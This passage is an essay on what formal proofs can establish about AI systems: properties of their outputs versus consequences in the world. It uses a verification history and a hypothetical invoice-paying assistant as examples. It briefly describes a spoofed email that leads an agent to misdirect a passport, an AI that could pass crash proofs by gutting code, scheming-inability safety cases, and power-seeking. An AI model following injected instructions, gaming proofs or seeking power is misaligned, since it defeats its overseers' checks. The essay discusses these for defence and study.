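# Proving what an AI model outputs and proving what it does in the world

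## Two kinds of requirement: what a model outputs and what follows from it

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets an exact written statement of what it should do. Testing covers the cases someone tries, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Hardware and software companies already use formal verification on critical components, and researchers would like to extend it to AI systems, including ones that write text, operate other software and spend money. How much can be proved about an AI system depends on the requirement. Some requirements concern only what the system outputs, such as that a reply has a certain format or never contains a certain string of characters, while others concern what happens in the world afterwards, such as that nobody comes to harm.

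### McCarthy's control tower

In his 1989 draft *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, the computer scientist John McCarthy made this distinction using the example of a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. The program can detect landing requests, whether an aeroplane has landed and cleared the runway, whether an aeroplane is too close to the one ahead, and whether a pilot has properly acknowledged an instruction. It can clear a pilot to land, or direct a pilot to follow a particular aeroplane or slow down. It puts the aeroplanes in sequence and clears each one after the previous one has landed and left the runway.

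One specification for this program relates its inputs, its outputs and its records of the situation. It might require that the program never issue a clearance while its records show an aeroplane on the runway. To prove this, one uses the program's text and the rules of the programming language to show that the program checks its records on every path that ends in a clearance. The proof does not involve the pilots or aeroplanes themselves. If a faulty sensor reports an empty runway while an aeroplane is standing on it, the program issues the clearance and still meets this specification.

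The other specification is that the aeroplanes land safely, and McCarthy listed the assumptions behind it. The sensors must correctly detect where the aeroplanes are. The radio must work so that instructions reach the pilots. The pilots must obey; the program can detect a missing acknowledgement, but a pilot may acknowledge an instruction and then do something else. The aeroplanes, including their brakes, must function properly. Every aeroplane must be part of the system, because one that never contacts the tower is not in the program's landing sequence and may land in the middle of it. Even careful study of the program's text could not establish these conditions, because they are not facts about the program.

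McCarthy held that safe landing is not a mathematical question unless there is a mathematical theory of how pilots and aeroplanes behave. Such a theory might assume that a pilot who hears "slow down" reaches a given speed within ten seconds, and that every aeroplane stops within a given length of runway. One can then calculate the distance between successive aeroplanes and prove that it never falls to zero. The proof applies to real pilots to the extent that they behave as the theory assumes. This did not trouble McCarthy, who argued that program verification of this sort is applied mathematics and shares whatever philosophical problems applied mathematics has. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge relies on a theory of steel in much the same way.

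He recommended writing both specifications for the same program and relating them, because a theory of the world may let us prove that if the program meets the input-output requirement, the aeroplanes will land safely. Software engineers later formalized this step. He was writing during a dispute over whether programs can be verified at all, and he thought that discussion of specifications without some such distinction was "doomed to confusion".

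### Doing something in saying it, and by saying it

McCarthy called the input-output requirement *illocutionary* and the safe-landing requirement *perlocutionary*. He took both words from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied utterances as actions in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962). In saying "Stop!" I order you to stop, which is an illocutionary act. By saying it I may get you to stop, which is a perlocutionary act. The control program's clearance corresponds to the order, and the safe landing corresponds to your stopping because of it. Austin remarked that a judge who hears what someone said should be able to decide whether it was an order, but cannot decide from the words alone whether it had its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* offers a rough test for the distinction: a person can promise or resign by saying "I promise" or "I resign", but nobody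 convinces anyone by saying "I convince you".

The analogy is loose in one place. Austin held that I have not warned an audience unless it hears me and takes my words in a certain sense, so even an illocutionary act depends somewhat on the hearer. McCarthy's illocutionary specification covers only whether the program issued the clearance, not whether the pilot heard it. McCarthy also used plainer names that avoid this problem. In *Elephant 2000* (1990), his proposal for a programming language for software that deals with people and with other organisations' programs, he wrote of *input-output specifications* and *accomplishment specifications*, the latter covering what a program accomplishes in the world.

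Austin also observed that in sufficiently special circumstances almost any utterance can have almost any effect, so nobody can determine an utterance's effects from its words alone. In one of his examples, you may convince me that a woman is an adulteress by asking whether it was not her handkerchief that was found in a certain man's bedroom. The sentence itself is harmless, and most people who heard it would not react to it.

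In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) apply Austin's distinction to present-day language systems. They complain that writing on AI uses "harm" for a type of system behaviour, for the impact of that behaviour, and for wider effects on society, which makes it hard to know what a given measurement measures. On their account, stereotyping is something a system does in an output, while the harm is an effect of the output in the world. They add that some effects occur at the moment of output, so that a stereotyping sentence entrenches a social hierarchy before anybody has acted on it. This makes the line between output and consequence less clear, but I doubt that it erases it, since there has to be a hierarchy in society for the sentence to entrench.

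### The terms

Imprecise terms cause problems in this field. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) to show that an AI model was incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers found no description of the system in the safety case, so they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the memory, tools and guardrails around it.

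Here the *model* is the trained AI system alone, a fixed object that turns inputs into outputs. The *environment* is everything outside the model that supplies its inputs or is affected by its outputs, including people and the software that carries out the model's instructions. The *interface* is the set of channels through which the model and environment can affect each other. In the control tower, it consists of the four things the program can detect and the three instructions it can send. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that the classic successes of verification, such as device drivers, had a well-defined interface, which AI systems often lack.

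A *specification* is a formal statement of required behaviour. A *proof* is a series of steps from stated premises to a conclusion. Each step follows by fixed rules, so a computer can check the proof. *Verification* means showing that something meets its specification. Checking whether the specification captures what people wanted is a separate task called *validation*.

*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) gives the usual notation. M ⊨ P means that M, the object under verification, satisfies the property P. M might be a program with several parts running at once, and P the property that the parts never get stuck waiting for one another. When M interacts with its surroundings, the notation becomes E, M ⊨ P, where E describes those surroundings. If M is a self-driving car, E covers traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. M is then the whole car, and the trained network that recognises objects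 is one component of it. Wing includes E to make the assumptions about the environment explicit.

An *output property* is a property that the model's input-output behaviour settles by itself. If f is the model, x an input and φ a condition on input and output, it has the form

∀x φ(x, f(x)),

which reads "for every input x, the input and the model's output together meet the condition". For a requirement that spans several exchanges, x stands for the whole sequence of inputs. A hostile environment can do nothing to a proved output property except choose x, and the proof already covers every x. A *consequence property* concerns what happens in the world, and with the very same model it can hold in one environment and fail in another.

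JSON is a plain-text format in which programs exchange structured data. A short program can check the requirement "the reply is valid JSON" from the characters of a reply. Proving that every reply of a large model will meet it may be very hard, because a neural network is, as Wing puts it, crudely a mass of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. That difficulty comes from the model's size, and the proof does not require knowing who reads the reply. The requirement "the reply harms nobody" does depend on the reader. A JSON reply that recommends two tablets of a common painkiller is sound advice for one reader and dangerous for another who is allergic to the drug. The characters are the same in both cases, so inspecting them cannot reveal who will read the reply.

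To prove anything about harm, one needs an *environment model*, a formal or simulated description of the environment on which the proof relies. *Sciduction* (2012) describes a verification tool as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. People usually write the environment model by hand, and if they get it wrong the tool can miss bugs. The traditional precaution is to include more behaviour in the model than can really occur. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* warns that for AI systems this is likely to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice. In the control tower example, if the environment model allows pilots to do anything, some pilot in it will ignore every instruction, and no control program can be proved safe. The proof therefore has to assume something about pilots, and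 it guarantees safety only if real pilots behave as assumed.

### An assistant that pays invoices

Consider an assistant built on a language model that reads a company's mail and pays its invoices. The company has approved 40 payees, and it has set a limit of 5,000 euros for a payment and 20,000 euros for a day. Its managers might ask for the following:

1. Every payment instruction that the assistant issues names a payee, an amount in euros and an invoice number, in a fixed format.
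2. No payment exceeds 5,000 euros.
3. No more than 20,000 euros leaves the company's account in a day.
4. Money goes only to the 40 approved payees.
5. Nothing that a stranger writes in an e-mail changes whom the company pays.
6. The company never pays for goods that it did not receive.

The assistant is imaginary, but *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works through a similar example. A travel agency's AI agent arranges a three-night trip for a family under a contract with three standing clauses: the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees; the passport may go only to the designated consulate; and every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the clauses will still hold. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. In the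 sample session, an e-mail that appears to come from the visa office asks for the passport to be sent to a different address, and the agent prepares to send it there. The Airlock rejects the request because the recipient is not on the approved list, without having to recognise the e-mail as a fraud.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for every agent, including a malicious one. They treat the question of when this amounts to safety in the world as separate. In the hotel clause, for example, no formula can decide whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint an "expert", a particular AI model with a particular prompt, to rate hotels from photographs and reviews, and they agree to count its verdict as the truth. If the photographs make a hotel look better than it is, the family may spend three nights in a bad hotel even though every clause holds. The budget clause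 has a milder version of the same problem, since it relies on the booking tool's description of what a booking can cost.

The rest of the evidence can test the claim that a proof about consequences depends on the assumptions in its environment model. For the payments assistant, a proof that the company never pays for undelivered goods would have to assume something about delivery notes and the people who sign them, so it would offer no protection if a warehouse clerk signed for an empty crate. To refute the claim, someone would have to prove a substantial property of the consequences from the model alone, for every environment in which it might be used. Even a proof that an isolated model can do little harm assumes something about the environment, namely that the model's outputs reach nothing and nobody, and connecting a network cable can make that assumption false.

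## What a correctness proof establishes: the dispute that began in 1979

A proof that aeroplanes land safely needs assumptions about pilots and brakes. Computer scientists and philosophers argued for more than ten years, at times bitterly, over whether a proof about the control program alone needs any assumptions. In each round, somebody pointed to another matter that a proof of correctness leaves to human judgement.

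The dispute became public in May 1979, when *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society for computing, printed an essay against program verification by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who had presented the argument at a conference two years earlier. The conference version, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that verification would fail at its main purpose of making people much more confident that a particular piece of software works.

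### Proofs that nobody reads

Their argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe theorems. Mathematicians usually publish arguments meant to convince colleagues rather than formal proofs with every step spelled out, and these arguments may be wrong. Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture in 1879, and Heawood found the fatal flaw eleven years later. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. When a third group's result agreed with the American one, the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

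On this account, theorems survive because other mathematicians referee and review their proofs, argue about them, restate them, generalise them and use them in their own work. When Paul Cohen announced his proofs about the axioms of set theory in 1964, very few logicians believed them, but by 1976 graduate students were routinely learning his method.

Proofs about programs get none of this attention. The theorems are long and apply to only one program, and their proofs are mostly tedious substitution. DeMillo and colleagues imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line input-output package to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find the message "VERIFIED", followed by a 20,000-line proof. They also expected little from machines that assist a human prover, since the human would still make mistakes and no colleague would look for them.

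The argument needs two premises: that people are right to believe a proof only after a community has examined it thoroughly, and that no community will do so for program proofs. The second is as true as ever. The first became much harder to defend in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. No human could read it all, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, declared "full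 confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had run several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

The organisations certified "both the statement and the proof", which require different kinds of checking. A proof checker can determine whether 17 million lines prove the last line. People who know what Riemann conjectured have to judge whether that line states the Riemann Hypothesis, and they can do so because the hypothesis is short and they have discussed it for more than a century. DeMillo and colleagues had noticed that the problems mathematicians care about are usually simple to state, whereas real programs are "detailed and messy". That part of their argument still holds. A machine can now check a proof, but a person still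 has to read the theorem, and a theorem about a working program may be long and tedious, with nobody else interested in reading it.

They also made a mathematical argument against automation, citing a result presented by Albert Meyer. It showed that a computer able to decide every formula of up to about 1,000 bits in a certain simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of a proton. This worst-case result rules out a machine that can decide every formula of that length, but a machine might still be able to find a proof for a particular program.

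### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the risen moon. Officials hastily conferred and launched nothing. They doubted the report because international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York.

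The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith told this story in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), addressed to a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war. He asked whether a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm. He drew three boxes in a row, with the computer and its program on the left, the real world on the right, and between them a simplified picture of the world in whose terms people write the program. Smith calls this picture a model, and it is an environment model in the sense used here. In the Thule designers' model, objects of a certain kind on the radar were missiles and there was no moon, so a program proved correct against it would have raised the same alarm. Logicians have an exact theory of how a program relates to the model, but Smith complained that nobody has one for how the model relates to the world, and that systems often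 fail there.

Smith's second example is a program that factors numbers. Its specification is to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The program tries pairs of numbers until it finds one that works. Smith leaves out the proof, but it takes two steps for a simple version of the program. This version tries A = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with every B from 1 to C for each A, and stops at the first pair whose product is C.

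- It returns a pair only after checking that A × B = C, so any pair it returns meets the specification.
- It always returns something, because the pair 1 and C passes the check.

Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14 instead of the hoped-for 2 and 7, and for every other number it likewise returns 1 and the number itself. The proof is sound, and this useless answer appears in its second step. Smith then adds the condition that neither A nor B may be 1, but a program that answers −1 and −14 would satisfy that. If −1 is excluded as well, no program can meet the specification for a prime number such as 13, so the programmer has to decide what should happen with primes, a question that didn't arise in the first version.

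The managers in the invoice example could make the same mistake. They require that no payment exceed 5,000 euros. An assistant that settles a 12,000-euro invoice in three payments of 4,000 obeys that rule and the daily limit. If the managers wanted a person to look at every large invoice, their rule does not require that, and a proof that the assistant obeys the rule will not reveal the omission.

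Smith concluded that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call this correctness, and proposed the name *relative consistency*. The name accurately describes what the proof establishes. He also granted that such proofs are useful, because trying to construct one makes people state their assumptions and reveals many bugs.

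He understated their value in one respect. He described the program and the specification as objects "of an extremely similar sort", both long and both prone to error, so that agreement between them would be weak evidence that either was right. That is true of some specifications, but others are far shorter than the program. "The program never reads memory that does not belong to it" is one sentence, and a reader can judge whether it is what she wants without reading any of the code. A proof that the program meets that specification is much more useful to her than a proof that it meets one as obscure as the code itself.

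Smith also stressed, correctly, that every picture of the world leaves things out, but an incomplete picture can still be right about the matter in hand, as his own examples show. Traffic lights are designed around a picture in which a vehicle contains a certain amount of metal and crosses at a certain speed. The picture ignores the temperaments of taxi drivers, which does no harm. It fails for a bicycle, which has too little iron to trigger the detector, and for a tractor that Smith once saw halfway across the junction when the cross-light turned green. Assessing a proof therefore means asking whether anything left out could affect the property proved. Far fewer things could affect whether a program stays within its memory than whether a radar echo is a missile.

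Smith put the state of the art at programs of a few hundred lines, which is now out of date, but his concern about intentions has held up better. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* on start-ups that now want AI to verify the world's software. Like Smith, Metz writes that someone must first write down how an application should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that happens once people start to use it.

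### Algorithms, and machines that run them

Another American warning system once raised a false alarm because a faulty chip put random digits into the count of Soviet missiles. The program and its specification could both have been correct. The philosopher James Fetzer based his case on this kind of gap between a program as a piece of logic and a program as something that makes a physical machine act. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that the whole idea of verifying programs depends on an ambiguity between the two. An algorithm is a logical structure, and one can prove things about it by deduction, as in geometry. A program running on a computer is what he called a causal model of that structure, a physical process that is supposed to follow it. Deduction alone cannot settle whether it does, because that is a matter of fact about the physical machine. He concluded that program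 verification cannot, even in theory, be a general and completely reliable way to guarantee performance.

Ten specialists in verification and software engineering signed a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, which had published Fetzer's article. They accused Fetzer of attacking a parody of their field and the editors of acting irresponsibly by printing it. They objected that people who verify programs do not offer the absolute guarantee that Fetzer had refuted, and know that their theorems concern mathematical descriptions of programs and machines.

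The logician Jon Barwise tried to reconcile the two sides in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 1989. He saw the quarrel as a case of an old question, how mathematics applies to anything. A theorem about a mathematical description also holds for the thing described if the description fits closely enough, and usually no mathematical proof can show that it does. On this view Fetzer had found a real gap, but every calculation in physics and engineering has the same gap, so it gives no special reason to give up on verifying programs. McCarthy, whose control tower example comes from the same exchange, gave much the same answer when he classed verification as applied mathematics.

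Tony Hoare's 1969 paper, from which much of the field descends, opens with the claim that all the consequences of executing a program in any given environment can, in principle, be worked out from the program's text by deduction alone. Taken literally, this is the view Fetzer attacked, and his argument defeats it. But later in the same paper Hoare came close to saying what Fetzer wanted him to admit. He looked forward to the day when people would have proved the program, its compiler and the hardware design correct, and said that the reliability of the electronics would still limit our confidence.

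Enthusiasts still sometimes make the strong claim. Ten AI agents recently built and proved lean-zip, a version of the compression software zlib, and kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* summarises the announcement as a guarantee that the program is "entirely free of implementation bugs". In October 2025 the company Succinct Labs announced that it was working with a partner to verify the correctness of all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran properly. By May 2026 a bug had been found in the system, and *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) described the achievement more narrowly, as proofs of strong security properties for certain parts of it.

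Much of the heat goes out of the dispute once the theorem appears with its condition attached. Let D be a written description of how a processor carries out instructions. What people prove has the form

D → (the program never does X),

which reads "if the processor behaves as D describes, the program never does X". This is a mathematical statement, and deduction can establish it. Deduction cannot establish D itself, as Fetzer rightly insisted. His pessimism, though, depends on the words "completely reliable". Anyone content with less than complete reliability will ask how good the evidence for D is, and for a processor it is rather good, because engineers design the chip to match the description and can test one against the other. Nobody designs pilots or the moon to match a description.

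The condition also applies to the output properties of an AI model. A statement of the form ∀x φ(x, f(x)) is about a mathematical function f, but a company runs software on particular chips, which round their numbers and occasionally break. To apply a theorem about f to the characters that appear on a screen, one must assume that the software and the chips compute f, or come close enough that φ still holds. One need not assume anything about the reader of the reply.

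### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently the strongest practical argument against verification was its cost. The operating-system kernel seL4, the standard example of verified software, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project, OSS-Verify, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. (A library is a collection of functions that other programs call, for instance to unpack a compressed file.)

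*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a pipeline that takes its specifications from a testing method called fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Many open-source projects already keep a *fuzz harness*, a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library's functions. OSS-Verify compiles the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds checks that make the program crash whenever it touches memory it should not, so a proof that it never crashes also proves that it never does this. The pipeline combines the program with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux to generate the statement to prove. Claude writes a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

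Write B for the compiled program, x for an input, and e for one combination of memory layout and answers from the operating system that the description of Linux allows. The theorem is

∀x ∀e (size(x) < 64 MB → the run of B on x under e ends normally).

A fuzzer tries a very large number of values of x, while the theorem covers every value up to the limit. When Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the pipeline generates a new statement about the repaired version. Claude could make a program crash-proof by removing most of what it does, so the developers penalise repairs and log every one for audit. The project covered 239 entry points and found hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger.

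The proofs are typically about 600,000 lines each, thirty times the length of the printout that DeMillo and colleagues thought absurd. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines. Nobody will ever talk these proofs over with colleagues, and nobody needs to, because the kernel accepts or rejects them. Strangers wrote the libraries for practical use, without proof in mind, so the claim that such code can't be verified is no longer tenable. The evidence comes mostly from the two companies that did the work, but they have released the proofs for 32 of the libraries, and anyone can run the checker on those.

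According to Lim and colleagues, anyone who relies on an OSS-Verify proof has to trust three things:

1. The harness and the exact wording of the theorem express what people mean by correct behaviour.
2. The formal descriptions of RISC-V and of a Linux process with a single thread of execution match real processors and real Linux.
3. The Rocq checker is sound, and so are the compiler, operating system and hardware on which it runs.

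The third is what remains of DeMillo and colleagues' worry about unread proofs. It is now limited to one piece of software that every proof shares, so one careful examination covers them all. The second is Fetzer's gap, confined to a description of a processor and an operating system. It matters in practice because most laptops and phones do not have RISC-V processors, so they run a different compiled program, to which the theorem does not directly apply. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports Anthropic's caution that verified software is not free of all errors, and that each guarantee extends only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in its own proof.

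Smith's worry is about the first item, and how serious it is depends on the specification. Some harnesses check for more than crashes, for example that data is unchanged after the library compresses and decompresses it. One of the main theorems about lean-zip is of this kind. The property is useful, but a program that never changes the data would also satisfy it, just as 1 and 14 satisfy the first specification for factoring. OpenNET describes a stronger proof, by Claude, that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format, which a program that never changes the data could not do. Engineers have been reading and implementing that standard since 1996, so the specification has had the kind of scrutiny that DeMillo and colleagues thought program proofs would never attract.

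If the payments assistant unpacked its e-mail attachments with one of the 123 libraries, and called the library the way the harness does, the proof would give the assistant's owners good reason to think that a malformed attachment cannot corrupt the program's memory.

### Two reads of forty bytes

Pre-QED, by Lim and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, appeared within weeks of OSS-Verify and addresses that proviso. Some of the group have spent a decade developing fuzzing tools. They object that a harness written for fuzzing usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so a proof about it covers only one way of using the library.

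They illustrate this with a small library they invented, which reads a stream of data in portions. One function opens the stream and records its total length and the current position, which starts at 0. A second copies up to a requested number of bytes from the current position and moves the position forward. A third closes the stream. If a caller asks for more bytes than remain, the reading function should reduce the request to the number remaining, but it mistakenly reduces it to the total length.

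The harness opens a stream, asks once for 64 bytes, and closes it. At position 0 the number of bytes remaining equals the total length, so the mistake makes no difference, and the theorem that this harness never crashes is true for every input up to 64 megabytes. Another program could legally open a 64-byte stream and read it 40 bytes at a time.

- On the first read the position is 0. The function copies bytes 0 to 39 and moves the position to 40.
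- On the second read the position, 40, is still short of the end, and the request for 40 bytes is smaller than the total of 64, so the function does not cut it down. It copies bytes 40 to 79.

The stream ends at byte 63, so the second read takes in 16 bytes that belong to something else. Attackers value such errors because the stray bytes may hold a password or a key. The proof was valid and the checker correctly accepted it, but the theorem was about a program that reads once.

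Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with a *verification harness*. It treats the input bytes as a list of instructions (open, read so many bytes, close) and carries out any sequence of them that the library's rules allow, skipping the rest. Since the input can encode any legal sequence, a proof for every input covers a great many callers. Such a proof is harder because the sequences can be of any length and the library keeps its position from one call to the next. It needs an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every call preserves. In the example, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the total length. It holds on opening, when the position is 0. If a correct reading function starts at position p in a stream of length n, it copies at most n − p bytes, so the new position is at most p + (n − p) = n. With the faulty function, the second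 read moves the position to 80 in a stream of length 64, so the proof fails at that step, which points to the bug.

Lim and colleagues built verification harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose OSS-Verify proofs are public. On average, the old fuzz harnesses call 22.1 per cent of the functions a library offers to other programs, and the new ones call 89.3 per cent. For cJSON, the share rises from 6.5 to 100 per cent. These figures measure only breadth, and a harness that calls every function may still call them in one fixed order. Lim and colleagues also found new bugs when they used the new harnesses for ordinary fuzzing. Nobody has yet proved the theorems that go with the new harnesses, which the group has published as a challenge to others.

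Their example shows how hard it is to write down "every well-behaved client", their phrase for what such a proof should cover. The printed harness keeps at most one stream open at a time, although they list several open streams among the legal uses of the library. It takes the length of each stream from a single byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. It sets the size of each read to a remainder after division by 64, so it requests at most 63 bytes and never the full 64, the one request that the old harness did make. Each omission is easy to fix once noticed, but none would stop a proof from going through. A caller who relied on that proof while reading two long streams at once would be outside its scope without knowing it.

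Somebody therefore has to read the harness. Lim and colleagues had AI agents draft each harness from the library's code and documentation, then checked it by hand against the documentation, and they report that light inspection was enough. They made no harness for OpenSSL or Mbed TLS, two libraries that programs use to encrypt their communications. Each has more than 2,000 functions, and they judged that a harness covering them all would be too large to review properly and that people should not trust a specification nobody has reviewed.

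## Deciding which kind a requirement is

A requirement is a consequence property if it could go from true to false when everything around the model changes but the model still gives the same output to the same input. A proof about the model alone cannot establish such a requirement, so readers can apply this test to a specification before relying on a proof.

In Wing's notation, a requirement R is a consequence property if there is some model M and a pair of environments E1 and E2 for which

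E1, M ⊨ R is true and E2, M ⊨ R is false.

If no such model and pair exist, R is an output property. One such model and pair is enough to show that R depends on the environment. To show that it does not, we can check that R mentions only the model and its inputs, as ∀x φ(x, f(x)) does. The definition uses "some model" because a particular model can satisfy a requirement for trivial reasons. For example, a model that always gives an empty reply sends no money to a fraudster in any environment, but "no money goes to a fraudster" is still a requirement about the world.

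A precisely worded requirement can still be a consequence property. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, arranges definitions of safety on a scale from explicit constraints, such as "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit", to abstract ones, such as "bad things do not happen". The speed rule is explicit, but it is a consequence property too, because the same throttle command produces a higher speed downhill and the limit changes from road to road.

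*Enriched MU-Calculi Module Checking* (2008) describes a related idea from computer science, module checking, in which a system is checked against arbitrary environments. This is stricter than the sorting test, which checks only whether the answer varies with the environment. A model that breaks its output format does so no matter who reads the output, so the format rule is an output property even though this model fails it.

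### Inputs that arrive, and outputs that somebody uses

An environment does two things to a model: it sends inputs, and it does something with the outputs. Requirements therefore fall into three classes.

Some requirements cover all inputs, so whether they hold doesn't depend on which inputs the environment sends. Requirements on format, range and forbidden strings are of this kind if they are stated for every input. "The assistant never outputs this string" could also mean only that it never does so in use, which may be true at a company where nobody sends the message that triggers it. A month of logs without the string supports only this weaker claim.

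Software can enforce a requirement on format directly. *ChopChop* (2025) describes constrained decoding, in which a language model builds its text piece by piece and a procedure discards any piece that would leave no valid way to finish the text. The procedure returns only texts that satisfy the constraint. The guarantee applies to the model and the procedure together, so both must be held fixed in the test.

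An output property may still be impossible to check in general. "No reply states a falsehood of arithmetic" is an output property, because the truth of an arithmetic sentence does not depend on who reads it, but no algorithm can recognise every such falsehood. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a *guard*, a program that inspects each output and blocks or passes it. It proves that if a model can produce every finite string, a guard that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Without such an algorithm, any guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Real systems limit the length of a reply, and for any fixed limit an errorless guard does exist, although the theorem gives no general method for building it. By contrast,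 a simple program can check a reply against a list of banned phrases in one pass.

Error rates belong to the second class, where the answer depends on which inputs arrive. Suppose the payments assistant misreads one typed invoice in 1,000 and one handwritten invoice in 20. At a company where 1 per cent of invoices are handwritten, its error rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.15 per cent. At a company where half are handwritten, the rate is 2.55 per cent. The claim that it misreads fewer than one invoice in 100 is therefore true at the first company and false at the second, even if both use its outputs in the same way.

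People who choose their inputs in order to cause errors make an average even less informative. Amer and colleagues put a lower bound on the expected loss from each use of a system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ,

where α is the probability that an adversary is the one using it, σ the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least that such an output costs. If one e-mail in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, half of those succeed, and each success costs at least 4,000 euros, the loss is at least 2 euros per e-mail, or 2,000 euros a day at a company that receives 1,000. The assistant could have an error rate of zero on honest mail and still lose this much. Amer and colleagues accordingly recommend that a tolerated error rate come with a stated distribution of use and a stated adversary. The figures for α and σ concern the inputs, whereas λ depends on what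 happens afterwards, for instance whether the bank can recall the money.

That last quantity introduces the third class, requirements that depend on what the environment does with the outputs. Here E1 and E2 can send the model the same inputs and receive the same outputs, yet the requirement can hold in one and fail in the other. Amer and colleagues represent a recipient as a function ρ from messages to actions. A message is forbidden if it leads ρ to a harmful action, so which messages are forbidden depends on ρ. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) addresses one such case, the same advice given to different users.

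### The six requirements on the payments assistant

By this test, only the format requirement on the managers' list is an output property as written. Something outside the model can make each of the other five false without changing any output.

| Requirement | What could make it false with the same outputs | Nearest output property |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed format for every instruction | Nothing | The requirement itself |
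| 2. No payment above 5,000 euros | The payment software reads 4,900 as pounds | No instruction names an amount above 5,000 |
| 3. No more than 20,000 euros leaves the account in a day | An employee pays other bills from the same account | Between two inputs that announce a new date, the amounts in the instructions total at most 20,000 |
| 4. Money goes only to the 40 approved payees | A fraudster has replaced a payee's account number in the company's records | Every instruction names one of the 40 payees |
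| 5. No stranger's e-mail changes whom the company pays | An employee reads the e-mail and makes the payment herself | Changing only strangers' e-mails never changes the payees in the instructions |
| 6. No payment for goods that never arrived | A warehouse clerk signs for an empty crate | No instruction without a signed delivery note among the inputs |

The right-hand column lists what somebody could hope to prove from the model alone. For the limit on a single payment, the output property achieves what the managers intend as long as one piece of software, which the company can inspect, works correctly. The daily limit needs the odd phrase about dates because the model learns the date only from its inputs. The output property for strangers' e-mails compares two runs of the model on different inputs, so it begins with ∀x ∀x′ instead of ∀x. It is a form of *noninterference*, the property that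 what one party does has no effect on what another can observe.

None of the six belongs to the second class. "The assistant misreads fewer than one invoice in 1,000" would.

### How much an action makes possible

People who worry about advanced AI often want a system that gains no resources or power beyond what its task needs. Whether a system meets this requirement depends on its environment as well as its output. Suppose the assistant outputs the same string in E1 and E2, asking the company's computers for a login, and gets one each time. In E1 the login opens only an archive of old invoices, and the assistant can reach only one end state. In E2 it opens eight systems, and the assistant can finish in any one of them.

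To measure the difference, suppose that nobody knows what the assistant is after, so each end state gets a value drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. The assistant then goes to the best one it can reach. With k end states, the expected best value is

k/(k + 1).

This is because if we draw one more random number, each of the k + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the extra one falls below the largest of the first k with probability k/(k + 1). The chance that a uniform draw falls below a given level equals that level, so the average value of the largest of the first k is also k/(k + 1). With one end state the average is 0.50, and with eight it is 8/9, or about 0.89.

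Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a general measure that agrees with this calculation. They work with *Markov decision processes*, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule T for the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function R assigns a value to every state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Their measure of the power that an agent has in state s is

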